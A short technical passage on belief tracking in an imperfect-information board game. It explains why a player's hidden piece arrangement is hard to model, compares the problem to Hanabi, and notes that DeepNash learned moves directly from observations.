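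The difficulty is within a single player's private variable, which has about 1.4 × 10^33 possible values. The positions of a player's pieces also depend on each other, since the player has only one flag and it can be in only one place. Keeping separate probabilities for each position would lose this dependence, just as it does for cards in Hanabi. DeepNash, a program that reached expert level in 2022, kept no explicit belief and learned to choose moves directly from what it had observed.
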